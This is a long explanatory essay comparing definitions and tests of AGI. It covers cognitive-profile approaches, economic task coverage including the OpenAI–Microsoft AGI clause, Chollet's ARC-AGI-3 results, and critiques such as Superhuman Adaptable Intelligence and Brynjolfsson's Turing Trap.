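Shane Legg, who co-wrote both frameworks, uses a simpler standard when he speaks for himself. In his talk *System Two Safety* (2023), he described AGI as an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". He now calls this minimal AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Minimal AGI is a lower bar than Competent AGI in any field where skilled people are a minority. It is still hard to meet, because one ordinary task that a machine cannot do is enough to disqualify it. According to the summary of Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), systems at the time were superhuman in language and knowledge but fragile in reasoning, visual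 understanding and continual learning.

Legg proposes a two-step check for minimal AGI that is, in effect, a very long version of Turing's oral examination. The system must first pass tests of all the typical tasks. Teams of people then get full access to its workings and spend months looking for a task that people can do and it cannot. He had earlier told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if nobody could find such a task "with some effort", the machine would be an AGI for all practical purposes.

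Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind about whether workarounds should count as abilities. A model that cannot store memories can reread its old conversations at the start of each session, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for real breadth. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, since outsiders often cannot separate a model from the software around it. They admit that a history quiz would then measure searching more than memory, and they would at least give the human sample the same tools. If a definition is about what a system can do, a successful workaround ought to count, much as a diary does for a forgetful person. A better argument against rereading, also made by Hendrycks and colleagues, is that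 it is expensive and breaks down on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. Longer tests could show whether that is still true.

### The claim that AGI has already arrived

A comment in *Nature* in February 2026 rejected the need for a complete human profile. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that current models have general intelligence and that it does not require similarity to humans. (Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing-test experiments.)

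Chen and colleagues propose judging machines as people judge one another, by collecting increasingly demanding evidence. Johnson, summarising their comment for UC San Diego, describes three tiers. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The second requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models have met the first two tiers, and that the third is not a fair requirement because few people meet it.

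These tiers consist of achievements, so a system could reach them despite gaps elsewhere in its profile. It could win an olympiad medal and score zero for memory storage. Chen and colleagues have a point about such gaps, since a person with severe amnesia may still reason and converse well, and few would deny that such a person has general intelligence. But that person could not hold most jobs or live alone, and a machine with the same gap could not do everything that people typically can. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, points out that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms were interchangeable. That matters because a machine with this memory gap might well have general intelligence without meeting Legg's standard for AGI.

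Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the CHC definition, even though the phrase "well-educated adult" comes from that definition. He selected and scored the definitions by himself, so his ratings are limited evidence, but the mismatch doesn't depend on them, because outperforming an adult on many tasks is a much weaker requirement than matching a full profile of abilities.

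Two replies in *Nature* objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that engineers know language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and that this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. He would accept a system as AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. But explaining how a system works does not settle whether what it does is intelligent. No machine that its builders understood could meet Vannacci's standard. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would fail it too, unless they were exempt simply for being the original case.

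The other reply came from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing success on benchmarks with flexibility in unfamiliar situations. They add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among pictures they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason abstractly.

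Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely mainly on a comparison of how people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. Anyone who checks the answers for confidence can see this difference, although the researchers present it as a hidden difference in process. It would count as a weakness in metacognition on DeepMind's list. The finding is a good reason to test more abilities, but it gives little support to the researchers' stronger claim that behaviour cannot reveal whether the underlying process is sound.

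### Whether the tests measure the same thing in machines

The most serious objection to this approach is that intelligence tests may not measure the same abilities in machines as they do in people. Each test samples only a small part of what a person can do. Repeating a string of digits, for example, is informative because people who do it well also tend to be good at keeping other things in mind, a link that may not hold for a machine. Psychologists call a test valid for a construct, such as working memory, if it measures that construct, and they established the validity of these tests by testing people.

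A high mark on one human test is a poor guide to what else a machine can do. A language model can repeat the digits in the digit test because they are still in its input. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same full marks for working memory with text, and counted GPT-5's better handling of long documents under reading instead. Abilities that go together in people can also be separate in a machine. A person who has learned calculus can store new information, but GPT-5 scored ten out of ten for mathematics and zero for memory storage.

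Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers must check psychological tests for suitability before using them on computers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that the wider debate has mostly ignored this problem, and that AI researchers have discussed general intelligence largely without reference to the work on testing people. It also cites AI researcher François Chollet's argument that, with enough data, developers can train a system to do well on a benchmark without giving it any general ability to reason.

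The best answer is to treat the tasks as what matters, rather than as samples of something hidden. A system that cannot name on Tuesday the person it met on Monday lacks an ability that people have, and we need no theory of human intelligence to conclude this. Morris and colleagues likewise say that finding one typical human task a system cannot do is enough to show that it falls short. An odd format can make a capable system fail, so Burnell and colleagues recommend testing each faculty in several formats.

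This answer works better when a system fails a test than when it passes one. Passing a memory test shows only that the system passed that test, so evaluators also need private questions, reworded versions and finally something like Legg's months of searching for failures. If they find none, the evidence for AGI comes from how thoroughly they searched, and CHC theory's record with human subjects adds little to it. Evaluators can still use the theory to decide which abilities to test, and it prevents a developer from leaving out an ability because its own model lacks it.

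Researchers might instead look for a comparable structure in machines by running factor analysis on many models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which a range of AI abilities improved together as training compute increased. This looks like the general factor in human intelligence, but it does not show that the abilities share a source, because a larger training run could improve many separate abilities at once.

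Even with valid tests, we would still need to know how a weakness in each faculty affects real tasks. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to show this, and they advise anyone deploying a system to test it on the actual work. An employer might reasonably skip the profile and start with that test.

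## The view that AGI should cover most paid work

An employer can find out how well a machine does a job by testing it on that job, rather than guessing from its score on a memory test. Economic definitions of AGI extend this idea from one job to most paid work.

### From Nilsson's employment test to the OpenAI Charter

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in the 2005 AI Magazine article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* To pass, programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines performed acceptably. The passage reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* lists 22 sample jobs, including dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, geographer and marriage counsellor. They came from an American list of more than 1,500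 jobs, according to Nilsson's 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*.

Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He answered that humans do all of those things, so human-level AI should too. But no single human does them all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) leaned towards Nilsson's test as a working definition and conceded this point, but replied that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the vocational exams if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with no need for sleep could train much faster. "Human level" then refers to what people can learn, not what one person knows. This fits Nilsson's plan to build general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

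He also relaxed the test as the article went on. At first the programs had to perform the jobs, but later it was enough that we could automate them, whether or not we did. He made this change partly because many existing jobs would disappear anyway, as buggy whip manufacturing had.

In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted Nilsson's aim as the "pragmatic goal" of a research roadmap. They ultimately wanted a machine with the broad range of general intelligence found in humans. But they thought human intelligence was too varied to measure comprehensively and in fine detail, so they used paid work as a stand-in.

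OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses paid work to define AGI, not as a stand-in for it: "highly autonomous systems" are AGI if they outperform humans at most paid work. The Charter does not cite Nilsson, and it treats meeting this standard as enough for AGI. Nilsson had claimed only that human-level AI would imply that most paid tasks could be automated, which leaves open whether automating them would be enough for human-level AI. The Charter also requires machines to do better than people, while Nilsson required acceptable performance. Its plural "systems" might include a large collection of specialist programs, which Nilsson had argued against building.

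OpenAI has worded its definition of AGI differently in different documents. In *The OpenAI Mission*, a March 2019 blog post, Brockman and Sutskever replaced "highly autonomous" with "automated" and imagined a computer system working "with minimal human input". The phrase "generally smarter than humans", which press reports used after the Astra launch, comes from OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*.

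### The case for counting paid work

Any definition of AGI has to specify which abilities matter, and how much. Using pay to decide this is less arbitrary than giving abilities equal weight, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, because millions of employers and customers have already shown what they want done by paying for it. A care home pays someone to calm a frightened resident, so that task counts even if no psychologist has a test for it.

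Pay is an imperfect guide to value. It depends on scarcity and bargaining power as well as usefulness, and parents who look after their own children earn nothing for it. Because a coverage figure leaves out such unpaid work, it should be described as a share of *paid* work. But these flaws give little reason to prefer weights that a research team chose for itself.

Paid work is also harder to fake than an exam. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, also has doubts about using human tests on machines, but those doubts don't apply to a machine that has reconciled a company's invoices for a year. A developer who tuned a model until it could reconcile any company's invoices would have built something companies need.

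However, this protection depends on how carefully people check the work. A machine might write a market report full of plausible invented figures, and a hurried manager might accept it. Nobody might notice until someone relied on the figures, which could be months later. Paid work is therefore hardest to fake when the trial lasts long enough for mistakes to have consequences.

Some people are interested in AGI because of what it would do to the economy. Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes Nilsson's claim about automating paid tasks in an essay on how AI affects productivity and inequality. A finance ministry that depends on income tax needs to know how much paid work machines could take over, and a paralegal wants to know whether they could take over hers. Task coverage addresses these questions directly, while a profile of mental abilities would help only after somebody had worked out which abilities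 each job needs.

### Coverage as a weighted sum

Suppose somebody has drawn up a list of *n* tasks. Let *wᵢ* be the weight of task *i*, and let *aᵢ* be 1 if the AI can do that task to the required standard and 0 if it cannot. Task coverage is then

*C* = (*w₁a₁* + *w₂a₂* + … + *wₙaₙ*) / (*w₁* + *w₂* + … + *wₙ*)

With equal weights, *C* is the share of tasks on the list. With hours as weights, it is the share of working time, and with wages, the share of the wage bill. To give partial credit, an evaluator can let *aᵢ* take any value between 0 and 1, such as the share of attempts that succeed. The Charter's "most" presumably means a *C* above one half.

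The arithmetic for calculating how much paid work an AI system covers is easy, but it first requires deciding which tasks to count, how to weight them, how good the work must be, how to treat cost, and how much human supervision to allow.

The list is hard to compile because tasks have no natural size. Brynjolfsson, quoted by MIT Sloan, counted 26 tasks in a radiologist's job, including reading medical images, which suits machine learning well, and explaining results to a patient, which suits it much less. An AI that could only read images would cover one task in 26, or about 4 per cent of the job. If the compiler split image reading into ten tasks, one for each kind of scan, the same AI would cover ten tasks in 35, or 29 per cent. The compiler also has to decide whether to include physical work and which base year's jobs to use, since the value of tasks changes over time.

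If tasks are weighted by hours or pay, splitting one large task into ten small ones doesn't affect the measure, because the ten together take no longer than the original. The choice between hours and pay depends on the purpose. A labour ministry worried about unemployment would use hours, so that an hour of a cleaner's work counts as much as an hour of a surgeon's, while a treasury worried about income tax would use pay.

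"As well as people" needs a more precise definition, because some workers are far better than others. An evaluator might compare the machine with the median person in the occupation, the best one, or the worst one an employer would keep. MIRI suggested using the exams that people take to enter each occupation, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial licence. These exams are convenient, but the doubt about giving human exams to machines applies to them too. The pattern of errors also matters, since a proofreader who does 99 documents superbly and ruins the hundredth may still be worth having, but a home health aide with the same record would not be.

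The Charter does not mention cost. Suppose an AI translates a contract as well as a translator who charges $200, but uses $500 of computing to do it. The task counts under the Charter's wording because the AI can do it, yet no client would switch. The survey terms HLMI and FAOL both require machines to be cheaper than workers as well as better. A definition that includes cost is closer to what employers would do, but coverage can then rise because computing became cheaper, even if the AI did not improve.

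Supervision is perhaps the easiest of these to overlook. If a clerk takes an hour to write up a case, but only 20 minutes to check and correct an AI's version, the AI saves the employer two thirds of the clerk's time. An evaluator might count the task as two thirds covered, as fully covered because the final document is good enough, or as not covered because the AI needed supervision. The phrase "highly autonomous" suggests the last answer, though it doesn't specify how many minutes of supervision are allowed.

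### Nine tasks out of ten

If every job consisted of the same ten tasks and an AI could do all but the tenth, its coverage would be 90 per cent by tasks. If the tenth task, perhaps dealing with upset customers in person, took up 40 per cent of paid hours, coverage by hours would be 60 per cent. Coverage by whole jobs would be zero, because every job would still need a person for the tenth task. If employers also paid twice as much per hour for that task as for the others, coverage by pay would be 43 per cent. The AI would therefore do "most" of the work when measured by tasks or hours, but not when measured by whole jobs or pay.

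All the figures are correct, but some are more useful than others. Consider a firm in this economy with 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, 16 of them on the tenth task. Forty full-time employees could do all 1,600 hours of that task. If the firm has no use for extra output, it could give the other nine tasks to the AI and dismiss 60 people, even though the AI cannot do any job from end to end. If demand for its product grew instead, the same 100 employees could support two and a half times the output. For a government preparing for either outcome, the figure of zero would be badly misleading and 90 per cent would be too high.

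The 60 per cent is a better guide if the firm can separate the tenth task from the rest, but sometimes it cannot. A doctor may need to examine a patient to explain the diagnosis, in which case an AI that did the examination would save less time than the examination takes.

Nilsson's fraction of jobs can also hide progress. In this economy, it would stay at zero while the AI went from mastering one task to mastering nine, then jump to 100 per cent when it mastered the tenth. It is the right measure only if the question is whether a machine could take over a job unaided.

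### Tests that hire the machine

Some proposals avoid much of this bookkeeping by testing the machine on the job. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described one that he called the "economic Turing test" in a July 2025 podcast, transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025). He said he had not invented it. An employer contracts an agent for one or three months to do a particular job. If the employer then decides to hire the agent and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed for that role.

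Mann would extend the test from one role to the whole economy by using a basket of jobs, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. If machines could pass for about half of the jobs, weighted by money, he would say we had "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI because it refers to effects on society and the economy. He added that the exact threshold did not matter much. In the formula, each *w* is the money attached to a job, and each *a* is 1 if the employer would hire the machine.

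In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026) proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" that lasts days instead of months. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs work that neither candidate has seen in advance, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking real calls, with feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

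Both tests combine human-likeness with task coverage, but in different ways. Mann's keeps the concealment from Turing's game, since the employer learns only afterwards that the agent is a machine. But an employer might recognise the machine by its speed and be more willing to hire it for that reason. Mann emphasises the hiring decision, so he would probably count this as a pass. If so, the concealment is mainly there to stop employers from favouring or rejecting a candidate because it is a machine.

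Ng drops the goal of having the machine pass as human, because he thinks developers now mainly want systems that do useful work. Like Turing, he lets the judge set anything. His test resembles Turing's oral examination, but with a few days' work instead of questions. Ng thinks a reasonable meaning of AGI is AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can, which is a definition based on mental abilities rather than economics. He uses paid work as evidence that a system has this range of abilities, much as Adams and colleagues did.

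Testing a machine by hiring it settles some of the inputs to the formula. The standard of quality is whatever would get a person hired or, in Ng's version, the work of a skilled professional. The machine gets the supervision a new colleague would normally receive. The list of jobs and their weights remain open. A machine that passed Ng's test as a call-centre operator would have shown that it could learn call-centre work, but Ng does not specify how many other jobs the judges should try. Someone must also choose the jobs in Mann's basket. Both tests suit remote work much better than dishwashing or roofing, which were on Nilsson's original list.

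Mann's test has the same weakness as counting whole jobs, because a hiring decision is all-or-nothing. The AI that can do nine tasks out of ten would probably fail the test in every role, because an employer looking for one recruit would notice that it couldn't do the tenth. It would then score zero, even though it could do 60 per cent of the hours worked in the economy.

*My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) proposes a cruder test that measures only how much money a machine makes. This test needs no list of jobs, but a machine's earnings depend on its market as well as its ability, and a single lucky trade might be enough to pass. OpenAI and Microsoft tried something similar on a much larger scale.

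### The Microsoft clause

The economic definition has been seriously tested once outside research, in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) collects the companies' public statements about it. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract used the Charter's definition almost word for word, with the singular "a highly autonomous system" in place of the plural.

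OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would do so too early. The worry was reasonable because OpenAI stood to gain from a generous count and Microsoft from a strict one, and the published definition does not specify which to use. For an AI like the one in the example above, OpenAI would have counted 90 per cent and Microsoft zero.

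A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial condition. According to a report by The Information that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the test of outperforming people at most valuable work, so a system would have had to meet both.

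The figure came from the limit on investors' returns. It protected Microsoft, whose rights would last at least until OpenAI's technology could repay the early investors in full. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on those investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). But the wording was less precise than a profit figure suggests, because it relied on a forecast of whether OpenAI's systems had the *ability* to make the required profit. The two companies could have disagreed about that as easily as about the share of work.

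In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). They also made less depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

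A panel removes the conflict of interest, but it does not supply the missing list and weights. The announcement did not explain how the experts would decide, and even if they agreed on everything a system could do, they might disagree about whether to count tasks or jobs. Neither company seemed to think of AGI as a single event. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had written in March 2025 that the first AGI would be just one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking."

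A joint statement in February 2026 said that the contractual definition had not changed. The amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April dropped the trigger and does not mention AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032. Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman's remark at the Astra briefing in September supports that inference. The day before the new deal was announced, Altman (2026) repeated in *Our principles* that OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define the term.

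The companies said they wanted greater predictability, and calendar dates and a cap on payments provide it. Their experience counts against using the Charter's sentence as a contract term, especially when one party profits from an early declaration. It is weaker evidence against task coverage, which they never tried to measure. To keep the trigger, they could have agreed on a basket of occupations, weighted it by the hours worked in a base year, and appointed examiners to run trials like Mann's. Each occupation would have needed one to three months of trial work. That would have been slow and expensive, though perhaps not excessively so for a contract worth $100 billion.

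## The views that reject both measures

A developer could score high on any fixed list of mental abilities or paid tasks by training a machine separately for each item. Some researchers would therefore measure how well a machine learns instead of what it can already do. Others object to making human abilities the target, or doubt that any threshold called AGI is worth defining.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

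In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He treats skill as merely the output of intelligence. A fair comparison between two learners must account for their priors (what each knew at the start), their experience (how much data or practice each had) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the tasks differ from anything they have met). Weights aside, Chollet's formula divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, then averages the result over the tasks.

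Suppose two machines start with the same knowledge and learn to sort a company's invoices equally well, but one needs 50 examples and the other needs five million. Task coverage gives them the same score, while Chollet would rate the first far higher. The company would notice the difference when the tax rules changed and it had only a few dozen invoices under the new ones.

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests based on his definition. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a reason to distrust rising task coverage. It argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and its answers can be checked exactly, as they often can in programming. Companies can pay for the knowledge and the checks one field at a time, so coverage would rise with investment even if the models became no better at learning things their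 developers had not prepared them for. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

Intelligence may involve more than learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday notion reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts that this efficiency is one sign of intelligence. An elderly judge may be slow to learn new software and still reason very well about law. An employer who buys a fully trained machine has little reason to care how many examples its training took, unless the work will change.

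### ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's two scores

In Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, a system saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other. Each puzzle was new, so memorised answers were no help, but developers could generate and train on huge numbers of similar puzzles. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with both ARC-AGI-1 and its successor. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's own colour codes (3 for green and 6 for magenta), which nobody had given it.

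ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go", so that players would need only basic ideas about objects, space, physics and other agents. Later levels combine what earlier ones taught. Of the 135 games, 110 are private.

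Scores depend on how many actions a player takes, including those spent exploring. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the AI took, the level's score is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Squaring heavily penalises systems that try everything until something works.

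The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but a typical person might fail several. Ten untrained members of the public attempted each game, and it qualified if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline for each level comes only from people who finished it.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Chollet said at the time that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Less than six months later, in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under one set-up and 99.9 per cent under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

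The two set-ups used different harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to the test. Under the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The "provider adapter" also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, so Astra could build on earlier work instead of reconstructing it from notes. The two headline figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but this explains little of the gap:

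| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. Keeping its earlier work evidently mattered much more than reasoning longer at each turn.

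The foundation had at first refused to use special harnesses for official scores. One custom harness had raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another, so its designers had presumably supplied much of the insight. But the features in Astra's adapter were not designed for these games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for retaining reasoning and condensing conversations, using results from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet agreed that general-purpose settings were fair if they were available to every customer and testers reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

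The 99.9 per cent score is the better measure of what Astra can do as a product. The people who set the baseline kept their memories between moves, so a harness that discards most of the model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage they didn't have. The standard score is more useful for comparing models and for testing whether a model writes down what it will need later. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

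The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 97 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with an adapter but 70.3 per cent under the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent. Even a model that anyone can download did well when researchers built enough around it. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, described a system that scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard without internet access. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs for each game. Frieder credited the result to many design and training choices, none decisive on its own.

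On the foundation's measure, Astra learned these games more efficiently than people. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. However, the test counts only actions and does not limit how long a model can reason between them. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, an average of about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set. Human testers were paid much less, about $13 for each game they attempted plus $5 for each one they completed.

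ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It had said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht had said of the original grid puzzles, "There's nothing about ARC that's general." Aguilera Briones likewise warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. These objections are fair, since Chollet's definition covers every skill a person can acquire and the test samples a narrow group of them. They count against treating a score of 99.9 per cent as proof of AGI, but not against measuring how efficiently a machine learns. A broader test might include learning a trade or an unfamiliar language.

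The foundation treats its tests as measures of the remaining gap between AI and people, and replaces each one as AI catches up. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, according to Faisal. Replacing the tests is a sensible way to direct research, but it makes forecasting harder because passing any one version does not settle whether AGI has arrived.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

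In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) go further than Chollet and would abandon the term AGI.

They arrange existing definitions along two axes. One runs from systems that can already do tasks to systems that can learn to do them. The other is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The definitions form three clusters. "Cognitive mirrors", such as the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, copy the range of human abilities. "Economic engines", such as the definition in OpenAI's Charter, focus on useful work. "Adaptive generalists" emphasise learning in open-ended settings.

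The map separates two questions that AGI definitions often combine. For example, a definition could count only paid work, as the Charter does, but credit a machine for jobs it can learn in a week as well as those it can do today. Nilsson's plan for general-purpose systems that people could teach was close to this.

Goldfeder and colleagues set three conditions for a good definition. It must describe something achievable, be consistent with its own claim to generality, and provide a way to measure progress. They reject the Charter's definition under the last condition, because testing performance at most valuable work would require an ever-growing set of tasks. They reject definitions based on human abilities as inconsistent, because they think human intelligence isn't general.

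Some critics of both measures argue that evolution equipped people for a limited set of problems that mattered to survival, and that people mistake these for all the problems there are because they cannot see the others. Walking feels easier than chess, yet computers mastered chess long before robots could walk well. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since programs on ordinary computers can beat him. People are also bad at many things that other animals do well, such as finding their way by echolocation.

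Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. In Goldfeder and colleagues' summary, Hassabis and Musk argue that a brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Being able to learn any one of those things does not mean performing well at all of them.

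Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people have neither universal intelligence nor the kind Hassabis describes. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments, which no person can do. Hassabis's version depends on the brain being equivalent to a Turing machine, which Goldfeder and colleagues doubt. Even if the brain were equivalent to one, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

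Goldfeder and colleagues are right that unlimited time and memory are a lot to assume. A person who would need ten thousand years to master a subject cannot learn it in any sense that matters to an employer. But "general" rarely means "unlimited". A general practitioner, for example, treats a wide range of complaints and refers the rest to someone else. Hassabis needs only the weaker claim that people can learn an unusually wide range of things, which Goldfeder and colleagues accept. They reply to this sort of objection that the wording of a field's ultimate goal matters, because researchers who think of humans as general may aim only to copy them. That is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't show that human-based definitions are incoherent.

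They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. This goal is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI, so they object more to the term than to the ambition. They expect to reach SAI through specialised systems, which they think will outperform generalist ones, and they measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They regard Chollet's definition as the closest to theirs, but object to his calling it general and using humans as the benchmark.

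Learning speed is not quite the same as Chollet's efficiency. A machine might master a game in two minutes by playing a million simulated rounds, which would be fast but inefficient by Chollet's standard. An employer with a good simulator would be happy with that machine, but a hospital could not let it practise a million times on patients.

Measuring learning speed with a single figure also requires a list of tasks. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and nursing in a year, while another takes a month to learn each. Which learns faster overall depends on how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", but they say they have not defined the term precisely, and they leave the choice between economic value, social agreement and other standards to later work. They consider the question largely separate from their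 argument, but it is more central than that. Although SAI removes the need to test every skill in advance, someone must still choose a fair sample of tasks and decide how much each one counts, as with task coverage.

### Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap

A machine that learns quickly could still learn only how to replace people. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson argued that imitating human abilities is the wrong aim for AI, however well researchers measure it. He later joined Hendrycks and colleagues in defining AGI by those abilities. The two positions are compatible, since someone can define a goal precisely and still think society should pursue a different one.

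His argument starts with the difference between automation, in which a machine does what a worker did, and augmentation, in which it helps people do what they could not do before. The more closely a machine matches a worker's abilities, the more easily an employer can replace the worker with it. Wages then tend to fall, workers lose bargaining power, and income and political influence pass to those who own the machines. The trap is that people without economic power would also lack the political power to change the arrangement. When machines augment people, employers still need them, so they can insist on a share of the gains.

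Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation sets too low a limit on what AI could achieve. He imagines that Daedalus, an inventor in Greek myth, had automated every job of his time, including making pottery, weaving tunics and mending carts. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from new goods and services, not from cheaper versions of old ones. A definition based on the range of human abilities and a measure that counts only existing jobs would both miss this kind of gain.

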